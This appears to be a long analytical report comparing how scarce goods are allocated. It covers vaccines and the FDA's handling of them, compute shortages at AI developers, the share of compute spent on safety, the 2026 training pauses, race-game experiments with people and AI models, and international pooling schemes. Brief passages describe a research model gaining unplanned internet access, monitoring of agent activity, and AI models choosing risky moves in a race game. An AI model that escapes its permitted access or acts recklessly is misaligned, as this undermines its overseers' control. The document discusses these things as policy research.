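A vaccine normally goes through small early trials, which check for common side effects and signs of an immune response. A phase 3 trial then compares thousands of vaccinated people with thousands who received a placebo. Only the phase 3 trial can show whether the vaccine prevents disease, and it is more likely to reveal rarer side effects.

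On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first COVID-19 vaccine. Moscow's state-run Gamaleya Institute had tested it on 76 volunteers and had not started its large trial. The vaccine's backers called it Sputnik V, after the satellite the Soviet Union launched ahead of the United States in 1957. Registration produced no extra doses, and Russia did not begin mass vaccination until December. National prestige explains the August date much better than a shortage of vaccine.

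The vaccine turned out to work, with an efficacy of 91.6 per cent in interim results from about 20,000 people, published in February 2021. But the WHO never authorised it, partly because its inspectors found problems at a factory. The European regulator began a review but did not finish it, and Brazil's regulator refused imports in April 2021. A Levada Centre poll early that year found that 62 per cent of Russians did not want the vaccine. Some of them would have refused any vaccine, so the early registration accounts for only part of the distrust.

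China also moved early, allowing its armed forces to use a vaccine from the company CanSino in June 2020 and starting to give other experimental vaccines to essential workers in July. By November the state company Sinopharm said that nearly a million people had received its vaccines, although their phase 3 trials were still running abroad. China had very few infections by then, so most of these people had less to gain from an early dose than a nurse in Brazil or Italy. India approved a home-grown vaccine, Covaxin, in January 2021, before its phase 3 trial had produced efficacy results.

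### The American regulator before the election

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine may go on sale, and in an emergency it can issue a faster permit that requires less evidence than full approval. It issued one in March 2020 for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, and withdrew it in June because the drug was unlikely to help against Covid-19. On 22 August Trump accused "deep state" officials at the FDA of delaying vaccine trials until after the November election. The next day the FDA authorised treatment with blood plasma from recovered patients. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, overstated the benefit and later apologised.

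Public confidence suffered. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who would probably or definitely take a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72 per cent in May 2020 to 51 per cent in September.

On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies published a joint pledge. AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi promised to apply for authorisation only after a phase 3 trial, designed to satisfy expert regulators, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge contained no numbers and no penalty. It also suited the companies, which would all have lost business if one bad product had put people off vaccines. Even so, it gave the FDA some protection from presidential pressure, because the agency cannot authorise a vaccine that no company has submitted.

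The FDA wanted vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months or more after the last dose, because most serious vaccine reactions appear within about six weeks. White House officials held back the guidance containing this standard. On 6 October the FDA published the standard anyway, in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then let the guidance through. Trump called it a "political hit job".

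The rule changed Pfizer's timetable. Its chief executive, Albert Bourla, had been promising to know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked. On 16 October he wrote that Pfizer could not apply for authorisation before the third week of November, when it would have enough safety data. Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. Judging by those dates, waiting for the safety data delayed the application by about 11 days. The delay mattered because more than a thousand Americans were dying of Covid-19 each day that winter, though Pfizer kept making doses in the meantime.

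The pressure continued until the vaccine was authorised. On 11 December, the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, reportedly told Hahn to authorise it that day or resign, though Hahn disputed this. The FDA's advisers had already voted in favour, so by then the White House could change the timing of the decision by a few hours at most.

Pfizer lost little to its competitors by waiting, because Moderna, its nearest rival, had to wait as well. A company could get ahead by recruiting volunteers faster or building production lines before it had results, but it could not get ahead in the American market by testing less. An AI developer that spends two more months on tests has no such assurance that its rivals will do the same.

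Outside authorities also decided when some trials could restart. AstraZeneca stopped its trials on 6 September after a British participant fell ill. Britain's regulator let them resume within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial closed until late October. AstraZeneca never got authorisation in the United States.

The protection worked within each market and was weakest where a government was judging its own national product. It also did not stop regulators from competing on speed. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine nine days before the United States, and a British minister said this showed that Britain was a better country. But British officials had saved time by reviewing data as it came in, and they had results from the same large trial as American regulators.

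### The plant in Baltimore

The clearest damage from shortage was in manufacturing. In June 2020 the US government placed a $628 million order with Emergent BioSolutions, largely to reserve capacity at its Baltimore plant. The plant later made the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Each vaccine uses a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into cells, so traces of one can spoil a batch of the other. If more suitable factories had been available, the government would have had little reason to put both in one building.

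Checks in March 2021 found that AstraZeneca material had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors visited the plant in April and found that it was poorly cleaned and that staff moved between production areas without proper precautions. Production stopped for more than three months. Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that almost 400 million doses had gone to waste. They also reported that employees had removed warning tags from suspect containers before an FDA visit.

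Auditors had already warned Emergent in 2020 about mould, disinfection and training, so haste was not the only cause. But the rush left the plant making two difficult products at once while it was still hiring the people to make them. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant, so the agency could keep the suspect doses away from American patients. Production was still lost, and a slower start might well have yielded more usable vaccine.

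### How AI developers ration compute

AI developers have rationed compute most visibly by limiting their customers' use. Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits in March 2026, while its sales were surging. CNAS reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, went further and stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on 19 July, after Kimi K3 attracted far more users than it had prepared for. According to 钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？*, the company said it would put all its existing compute into serving current subscribers. It must have put some into development before long, because it released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October.

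Customers then complained about the new model's limits. 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes people on the 199-yuan monthly plan who nearly used up their allowance after a few complex tasks. One developer compared two 699-yuan accounts over 49 requests and estimated that the old plan had given 1.94 times as much use as the new one, though the test is too small to generalise from. Moonshot had meanwhile cut its prices for software developers from 20 to 13 yuan per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads, and from 100 to 68 yuan per million that it writes. Lower prices for developers and tighter allowances for subscribers suggest that the company preferred customers who pay per use to those on a flat fee.

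虎嗅网 adds that research and customers compete for the same chips at Moonshot, so a successful model leaves fewer chips for research. This affects small developers more because they have fewer chips to divide. Epoch AI's *keeping up with the gpts* puts Anthropic's compute spending last year at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. It notes that developers with less compute find it harder to run experiments, train larger models and serve many users, so they try to use what they have more efficiently.

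Moonshot expects its research to slow if American rules cut off the chips it rents abroad. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the company thought the gap between its major releases could double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

A longer gap between releases leaves more time for safety tests, if the testers can get chips. But a company that has waited a year for a new model has more reason to release it as soon as it is ready. None of the reports describes how Moonshot tests its models, so it is unknown whether the delay helped or harmed safety. The shortage fairly clearly caused the delay, because competition gave Moonshot strong reason to move faster.

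The shortage also affects safety researchers outside the companies. CNAS warns that high compute prices could push academics out of the field. Academic AI safety research would suffer along with the rest, and companies do not always have a reason to fund the studies outsiders would choose. Congress has approved $30 million for a national programme that gives researchers computing power, while the largest cloud companies planned to invest about $690 billion in 2026.

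### How much of the compute goes to safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute for safety. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and said it would devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date to this work over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 per cent. OpenAI dissolved the team and published no figures showing how much compute it had received.

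The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it bought later. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has been roughly tripling each year. If its stock of chips had grown at that rate, OpenAI could have kept its promise while the safety team's share fell from 20 per cent to under 7 per cent after one year and about 2 per cent after two.

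The episode is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a developer took compute away from safety, but it does not show why. Accelerators were scarce in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI also had competitors and a fast-growing product. With plenty of chips, it might have met the requests without taking compute from other work, or it might equally have used the extra chips for larger models.

Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent for one week in July 2026 is the more informative disclosure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company calls it a conservative estimate. The figure leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, and compute for the filters that screen how models are used. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

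A small share of a very large total can still be a lot of compute. An estimate by You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If about two thirds went to research, as in the first half of the year, and 6 per cent of that went to safety, the company spent roughly $400 million on safety compute in three months. That is more than MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on all their research compute in a year. The $400 million figure extrapolates one week's safety share to the whole quarter, so it could easily be wrong by half. But it shows that if every developer had to spend the same percentage on safety, the amounts would differ greatly.

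Some safety work is limited more by staff than by chips. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' activity each week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. More chips would let the company check more of the rest automatically, but would not give the reviewers more time. A chip shortage therefore probably does little harm to human review, though competition for experienced staff could do considerable harm.

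Anthropic wants other developers to publish the same measure. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But outsiders can count chips far more easily than they can tell what the chips are doing, and Anthropic concedes that companies would need a common method and independent checks before anyone could compare their figures.

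### The pauses of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, during the compute shortage, two of the leading developers stopped or delayed work on their most capable models while they had close competitors.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection.

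Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said the delay was meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers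 from capabilities research to safety research.

Neither company gave a lack of chips as a reason for pausing, and both had strong rivals at the time. The pauses are therefore evidence against the simplest account of racing, in which a developer never stops unless the others do. But they were short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) includes an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that Anthropic's delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland welcomes the essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks this requires an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter than that.

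A company may also lose less by pausing during a shortage, because it can give the chips from a delayed large training run to customers or smaller experiments. In a glut, those chips might stand idle. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, but nobody has published how it used the freed chips, so this remains a guess.

Rivalry may sometimes raise standards. Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial competition also pushes standards down. This is his account of his own company, and he gives no figures. The effect is plausible for practices that employees can see and care about, but less so for an extra month of testing that few outsiders would hear about.

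### Chips or algorithms

How much a shortage can slow the race depends on what drives progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to models' recent gains in ability. Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and that outside estimates had typically been too high.

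Many companies could do 10²⁶ calculations. About 20,000 H200 chips would take three months, each running at a third of its full speed of 1,979 trillion calculations a second. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's site at Abilene had five times as many chips, of a newer type.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports an Anthropic clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, which makes the claim more striking. But Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that the claim covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more.

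The larger qualification is that final training runs use only a minority of research compute. Researchers find better algorithms by trying ideas, and each trial takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a developer lost half of its research compute and nothing else changed, progress would slow to about 73 per cent of its former speed (0.5^0.45). Making up the difference would take 76 per cent more research labour, from people or AI systems. METR attributed 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute the company would have bought to keep its more productive researchers busy.

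Kaplan does not dispute that experiments need chips, and calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two positions are compatible because a shortage would slow progress mainly by limiting experiments and would do little to stop a developer that already knows a good method from training a capable model. This may partly explain why a six-week delay to one large run gains so little time.

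### Races in the laboratory

Experiments can hold other factors constant, which never happens in the real industry. The closest test so far is a race game that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with 338 people. Players responded more to each other than to the danger, which the game's rules help explain.

In each round, a player earns 1 for choosing Safe when the opponent does too, and 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players get 50 each. A winner can suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

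In a nine-round race, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who always choose Safe each end with 9 + 50 = 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The expected result is 0.9 × (8 + 2.4 + 100), or about 99. The smallest lead is worth so much that even a severe maximum risk does little to discourage the first Unsafe choice. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

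In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to seven AI models, with 60 player records for each. They compared how often the models and the human players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

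Behaviour varied widely from person to person, while each model mostly kept to a narrow range. The rates of Unsafe play are weak evidence of how safe the models are in general. Pham and colleagues first tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game was the same.

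The experiments also included races with three to five players. In the standard version, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent), much as people tend to. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the order reversed, with 63 per cent for leaders and 50 per cent for those in last place. Adding players did not steadily raise or lower the rate of Unsafe choices. The experiments give some support to the idea that rivalry makes people more reckless, but much less to any general rule about AI models.

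Neither study varied scarcity. The players had no chips or budget, and Unsafe moves used no resources. A test of scarcity could give each player ten chips a round to divide between speed and safety checks, then cut that to five for both players in some pairs and for only one player in others. Changing the size of the prize separately would show how much of any effect came from rivalry.

The American rule on renting chips abroad may soon provide a rough real-world test. From mid-February 2027, start-ups such as Moonshot could lose a much larger share of their compute than Alibaba and Tencent. If the gap between Moonshot's releases doubles, researchers could check whether it spends the extra months on testing. They would need to know how long each company tests a model and how much of its compute the testers get.

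## Allocation schemes tried under shortage

No rule for sharing accelerators between countries has been in force long enough to judge, because the United States withdrew the country caps in its AI Diffusion Framework before they limited any trade. Governments have more experience sharing other goods. They have pooled orders and swapped deliveries of vaccines, divided scarce metals by agreement, and released emergency oil stocks together.

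These schemes can be compared on four questions: whether buyers who could have managed alone stayed in, whether goods moved while people still needed them, whether anyone could enforce the promises, and whether the scheme increased supply or only divided what already existed. COVAX did badly on the first three, because rich members bought elsewhere, doses came late, and most of its contracts lacked enforceable delivery dates.

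### The European Union's shared contracts

Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands began buying vaccines together in May 2020, and by mid-June they had a deal with AstraZeneca for up to 400 million doses. They could have continued without the rest of the EU, but the European Commission took over the deal and negotiated for all 27 members (European Court of Auditors, *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement*, 2022). By November 2021 the Commission had signed 11 contracts worth about €71 billion.

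Each country could buy a share of the doses in proportion to its population. Austria's share was around 2 per cent, according to the Austrian Court of Audit's *COVID-19 vaccine procurement*. If a country ordered less than its share, others could take the rest. Officials called this second stage the "bazaar", London South East reported. In January 2021, for example, members agreed to divide 200 million Pfizer doses by population and open a "pre-Bazaar" for 100 million optional ones, according to a meeting record published by the Dutch Ministry of Health.

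Letting countries take doses that others passed up helped keep the large countries in the pool. Germany could get more than its share of a vaccine it wanted without leaving, and a country with little money could avoid paying for expensive doses. But a country that passed up doses got nothing in return except the money it saved, and had to choose before anyone knew which makers would deliver.

Several EU members bought only part of their Pfizer share and relied on AstraZeneca's vaccine, which was cheaper and easier to store. Agence Europe's *Distribution of 10 million doses of Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine divides Member States* (2021) repeats figures that were circulating on Twitter, so they are only a rough guide. By those figures, Latvia had bought 41 per cent of its Pfizer share, Croatia and Bulgaria about 46 per cent each, Slovakia 56 per cent, Germany 111 per cent and Denmark 126 per cent.

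When AstraZeneca's deliveries collapsed, countries that had relied on the company fell behind. By 14 March 2021 Austria had received 18.6 doses per 100 adults, Bulgaria 7.8 and Latvia 6.5, according to The Brussels Times' *EU vaccines distribution*. Austria's chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, and the leaders of five other countries complained that deliveries were not following population. The Commission replied that the member states had added the flexibility that allowed this, and it was up to them to remove it.

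The governments chose a smaller correction. Pfizer and BioNTech had agreed to deliver 10 million doses earlier than planned, in the second quarter. On 31 March, ambassadors failed to agree on how to divide them, but most reached a deal the next day. Reuters reported that Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia would share 2.85 million "solidarity" doses on top of their normal shares. Nineteen countries gave up a third of what they would have received from the early batch. Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovenia kept their full shares. Austria, which had led the campaign for a correction, explained that the Czechs needed more doses than the deal gave them.

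The effect varied widely between countries. Croatia said it would get 747,000 extra doses, enough to give two doses to about 9 per cent of its people, while Estonia got 62,000. The donors gave up little, and only briefly. Two weeks later the European Commission (2021) announced that Pfizer and BioNTech would bring forward another 50 million doses, shared by population, which raised their total for the quarter to 250 million. The solidarity doses came to about 1 per cent of that total. The deal shows that rich members would give up a few weeks' advantage when they expected plenty soon afterwards. It doesn't show whether they would have given up a third of their doses in January, because nobody asked them to.

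The EU's vaccine pool was slower than its strongest competitors, Britain and the United States. Britain set up its vaccine task force on 17 April 2020 and the United States announced its programme on 15 May, while the EU's steering board began work on 18 June. The EU lagged behind both countries in the first half of 2021, but by the end of the year it had received nearly 952 million doses and fully vaccinated 80 per cent of its adults.

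Enforcement was weakest against the vaccine makers. Four of Britain's five early contracts gave it priority in some form, but none of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave the EU priority. Four of the EU's 11 contracts also released the maker from liability for late delivery. By the end of June 2021, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson had each delivered only a third of the agreed volume. The Commission learned from this, and two of its 2021 contracts gave the EU priority from 2022 onward, with penalties, though by then it needed priority much less.

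The pool's effect on supply is harder to measure. The Commission had paid makers more than €2.55 billion in advance by the end of 2021, which helped them build capacity. But it set up a task force on production only in February 2021, eight months after negotiations began. The auditors credit the task force with helping to resolve bottlenecks, such as shortages of bioreactor bags and filters, but could not tell how much extra output resulted. They think much of the growth in output came from the makers' own decisions in response to contracts with the EU and other customers.

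The 27 countries' shared market and open borders are a better explanation than low prices for why members stayed. A German government that outbid Slovakia for vaccine would have suffered for it in other negotiations. The EU paid about €15 a dose on average and Britain about £10, or roughly €12, though the comparison is loose because the two bought different mixes of vaccines.

### The African Union's pool

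African governments had joined COVAX, but it planned to cover only a fifth of each country's people at first. In November 2020 the 55-member African Union set up its own buyer, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT), and aimed to vaccinate 60 per cent of the continent's people.

AVAT's main problem was that vaccine makers would not reserve doses without money or a guarantee, and many of its members had neither. The African Export-Import Bank, a development bank owned largely by African governments and investors, solved this by guaranteeing up to $2 billion of purchases (Ojiako, 2023, *Innovative health financing mechanisms*). Countries that could not pay on delivery could repay the bank over five years. In April 2021 the bank paid Johnson & Johnson $330 million in advance, according to UNICEF UK's *AVAT to partner with UNICEF in scaling up vaccine deliveries*.

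UNICEF USA (2021) reported that the contract covered up to 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's single-dose vaccine by the end of 2022, with an option on 180 million more. The advance payment came to $1.50 per dose, not counting the option. Without the bank, AVAT would have had to wait for 55 parliaments or for donors to provide the money, the same delay that held up COVAX in 2020.

AVAT signed its vaccine contract in March 2021, long after the EU and the United States had signed with the same company, and the first shipments began that August. Devex's *Europe receiving 10M COVID-19 vaccine doses produced in South Africa* reports a schedule of 6.4 million doses in August, 10 million in September and 31 million a month from January 2022. Meanwhile, Aspen Pharmacare, the South African company filling vials for AVAT, was also filling them for Europe.

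In June 2021, Aspen's plant had to destroy 30 million doses because it had received contaminated material from the Baltimore factory that spoiled Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in March, according to African Business' *30 million Johnson&Johnson vaccines destroyed in South Africa* (2021).

The exports to Europe caused an outcry once the press reported them. Health Policy Watch's *Europe Agrees to Return Millions of Imported Johnson & Johnson Vaccines* reported that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, raised them with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who agreed to send millions of doses back. The Associated Press (2021) quoted the AU's vaccine envoy, Strive Masiyiwa, as saying that doses from the plant would now stay in Africa.

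This was the pool's strongest moment, mainly because the factory was in South Africa, whose government was prepared to press for the whole continent. The contract contributed little. COVAX's largest supplier was also in a member country, India, but India kept the doses for itself. In both cases, the outcome depended on what the host government wanted.

Impouma, Mboussou and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccination rollout in the World Health Organization African region*, found that 47 African countries had received 625 million doses by late June 2022. Of these, 66 per cent came from COVAX, 24 per cent from donations by single governments, 8 per cent (about 50 million doses) from AVAT and 2 per cent from recipient governments' own purchases. AVAT therefore delivered about four times as much as its members bought on their own, but far less than it had ordered.

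AVAT also helped distribute donated doses. According to *Between Ambitious Strategies and Reality*, it sent about 925,000 donated AstraZeneca doses to 13 countries in March 2021, and the AU's health agency passed doses that some countries could not use before they expired to others. The Presidency of South Africa's *Joint statement by South African Government and the African Vaccination Acquisition Trust* reports that AVAT had handled more than 100 million donated doses.

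Supply expanded too late. In March 2022 Aspen won the right to make and sell its own brand of the vaccine in Africa. Polity (2022) reported that by August Aspen had received no orders and was warning that it might close lines able to make 450 million doses a year. Only a fifth of African adults were fully vaccinated, but many people no longer felt at risk. Health Policy Watch's *Call to Save African Vaccine Producer Aspen as Countries Opt for Donations* describes governments choosing free donated doses instead, which made sense for each of them but left Aspen without customers.

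### The Pan American Revolving Fund

The Americas already had a pool. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which is also the WHO's regional office, has run a Revolving Fund for vaccines since 1979. Each country tells PAHO how much of each vaccine it needs. PAHO adds up the orders, invites bids from makers whose products meet WHO standards and usually accepts the cheapest bid, sometimes with another supplier in reserve. A country that buys 500 doses pays the same price per dose as one that buys a million.

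Countries that buy vaccines through PAHO's Revolving Fund have 60 days after delivery to pay, without interest. According to PAHO's *The Revolving Fund for Access to Vaccines, an Engine of Equity*, the money for this credit comes from a 4.25 per cent fee on purchases. On a $1 million purchase the fee is $42,500, of which $25,000 goes into the common fund and $17,500 pays for administration. The fund therefore grows as members use it and does not depend on donors.

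PAHO gives two conflicting estimates of how much countries save by buying vaccines through its Revolving Fund. It reports in one place that vaccines cost 75 per cent less through the fund, and in another that countries would have paid 75 per cent more outside it. If a dose costs $1 through the fund, the outside price would be $4 in the first case and $1.75 in the second. The second estimate, a saving of about 43 per cent, is based on 13 common vaccines bought between 2018 and 2022 and is more believable.

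Large countries could negotiate good prices alone, yet they have stayed in the fund for more than four decades. Carla Vizzotti, then Argentina's health minister, argued that the fund's low prices also helped them when they ran their own tenders. Habit and law also help keep countries in. *Assessing perceptions of establishing a vaccine pooled procurement mechanism* reports that 29 of the 35 countries in the region have passed immunisation laws that formalise their participation, and that the fund has reduced how often countries run out of vaccine.

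The pandemic was a much harder test, but the fund faced it mostly as part of COVAX. Bermudez and Machado (2026), in *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America*, found that PAHO made the fund one of COVAX's two buying agents and did not start buying COVID-19 vaccines separately until August 2021. COVAX had supplied 155 million doses to the region by October 2022, about 10 per cent of all its vaccines, and the fund handled 73 per cent of those doses.

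The larger and richer countries had bought vaccines elsewhere by then. Chile, with 20 million people, bought more than 80 million doses, mainly from Sinovac, and Peru bought five doses per person. At the end of 2022, seven Caribbean countries had still not reached the 40 per cent coverage that the WHO had wanted by the end of 2021. Reluctance to be vaccinated probably accounts for part of that.

One official told Bermudez and Machado that PAHO's move in the summer of 2021 was "too late". Another defended the delay, saying an extra buyer would have increased competition for the same doses. The second argument is sound in that another bidder in early 2021 would not have increased the vaccine supply. But the same was true of every national contract, and PAHO's restraint did not lead Chile or the EU to hold back. The delay hurt small countries that had relied on the fund for decades.

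The fund has since worked harder on supply. The share of its purchases from producers in the region rose from 1.5 per cent in 2020 to 23 per cent in 2025, according to fundsforNGOs (2026), and PAHO expects it to reach 40 per cent soon. A pool that buys steadily can give a new factory the orders that Aspen never got.

### Swapping doses

Some governments shared vaccines without a pool. In July 2021 Israel had about 700,000 Pfizer doses due to expire at the end of the month, and most adults there who wanted the vaccine had already received it. South Korea faced a new wave of infections and was waiting for its own Pfizer order. Israel sent the doses at once, and South Korea promised to return the same number from deliveries due in the autumn.

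South Korea and Israel both gained from the swap, although it did not change the number of doses made. South Korea vaccinated people about two months earlier than it otherwise could have, and Israel exchanged doses it would have thrown away for fresh ones. In a larger swap that September, Britain sent Australia 4 million Pfizer doses in exchange for the same number by the end of the year.

Vaccine swaps depend on doses arriving in time to be used and on the lender trusting the borrower to repay. In June 2021 Israel had agreed to a similar swap with the Palestinian Authority for at least a million doses, but the first batch, of about 90,000, was so close to expiry that the Authority cancelled the deal the same day. South Korea had about three weeks to use the doses it received from Israel, and a health service that could give them in that time. No court could enforce South Korea's promise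 to repay, but a government that failed to return vaccine would have struggled to get another swap.

The swaps worked without anyone having to be generous, which is their main advantage over a pool. But their use is limited, because a country with no order of its own has nothing to offer in return.

### Raw materials during the Korean War

Governments have divided scarce goods among themselves before. When the Korean War began in 1950, countries rushed to rearm and to stockpile metals. Shortages worsened after Chinese troops joined the war, and many governments asked for international coordination, according to *International Materials Conference* (1951), a summary in the journal *International Organization*.

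The International Materials Conference began work in Washington in early 1951. A Central Group of eight governments and two regional organisations monitored raw materials in general. It set up seven committees, each covering one material or a few related ones, with about a dozen of the main producing and consuming countries as members. *The International Materials Conference*, an account published in New Zealand, counts 27 participating countries. The Soviet Union and its allies did not take part.

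A committee estimated world production of a material and each country's needs, then recommended how to divide the supply, usually for the next quarter. For metals, it recognised three kinds of need: defence, strategic stockpiles and essential civilian use. Small countries got specific amounts. Israel, for example, was allocated 100 tonnes each of copper and zinc for the second quarter of 1952, an increase on 1951, according to JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952).

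The conference could only recommend plans, which each government carried out by controlling its own firms' purchases or use. The conference's first annual report, as summarised in *International Materials conference* (1954), counted members' prompt acceptance of the plans as part of its major accomplishment. This was the conference's own assessment, and accepting a plan did not guarantee that a member would follow it.

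The strongest members also kept bargaining in private. Records published by the US State Department show American officials telling their British counterparts that an offer was too small to justify nearly as much steel as Britain wanted. The United States and Britain stayed in the conference but did not rely on it for their most important supplies.

The conference stopped allocating materials soon after shortages eased. In November 1952 a British minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1952) that it was still allocating copper, sulphur, tungsten, molybdenum, nickel and cobalt. It had stopped allocating zinc and newsprint because supplies had improved, and the committees for wool, cotton, and pulp and paper had closed in September. The conference ended in 1953. Some committees had studied how to raise production over several years, but the shortages passed so quickly that slower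 rearmament and increased mining in response to high prices probably did more to end them.

The conference's members had an unusual reason to cooperate, since most of the big ones were rearming against the same enemy. If an American factory went without nickel so that a British one could make jet engines, that still served American policy. The conference is therefore better evidence about sharing among allies than about sharing among rivals.

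### Oil sharing and oil stocks

In 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. Importing countries competed for what was left, and prices roughly quadrupled. The following year a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) and agreed how to share oil in the next emergency.

The sharing system was to start when the group as a whole, or any one member, lost at least 7 per cent of its normal oil supply. Members would first cut consumption, by 7 per cent in a moderate emergency and 10 per cent in a severe one. They would cover the rest of the gap from emergency stocks and then move oil from members with more than their entitlement to members with less.

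Suppose there are only two members, and each normally imports and uses 100 barrels a day. An embargo cuts the first country's supply to 80 and leaves the second's at 100. The group has lost 10 per cent of its supply, so each country cuts its consumption by 7 per cent, to 93. Together they need 186 barrels and have 180, so each draws 3 from its stocks. Each is then entitled to 90 barrels of new supply, and the second country must pass 10 to the first.

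The founders of the International Energy Agency designed its oil-sharing system to start without hesitation. Once the agency's staff found that supply had fallen far enough, sharing would begin unless a large majority of members voted to stop it. No emergency has ever triggered it. When the Iranian revolution cut exports in 1979, the group's total loss stayed below the 7 per cent threshold. Sweden sought help under the rule for single countries, but the agency did not activate the system. Companies and governments rushed to fill their tanks, and the price of oil more than doubled. The threshold was based on the size of the supply loss, but most of the damage came from panic buying, which a modest loss was enough to start.

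In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane judged that the International Energy Agency failed in 1979 and did somewhat better in 1980. When war between Iraq and Iran cut supplies in 1980, officials urged companies to use their stocks instead of bidding for more oil. Stocks were also much higher by then, which made the advice easier to follow.

Joint releases of oil stocks became the International Energy Agency's main tool in practice. Members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports. They released some together in 1991 at the start of the Gulf War, in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, in 2011 during the war in Libya, and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The two 2022 releases totaled about 180 million barrels.

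Governments give up much less in a release than in sharing, because no member has to hand over a tanker bound for its own ports. Each sells some of its own oil into a world market, and the extra supply lowers the price for everyone, including countries that released nothing. Members are therefore tempted to contribute too little, but the cost is small and the others can see who contributed. France, which stayed out of the agency in 1974 partly to protect its relations with Arab producers, joined in 1992.

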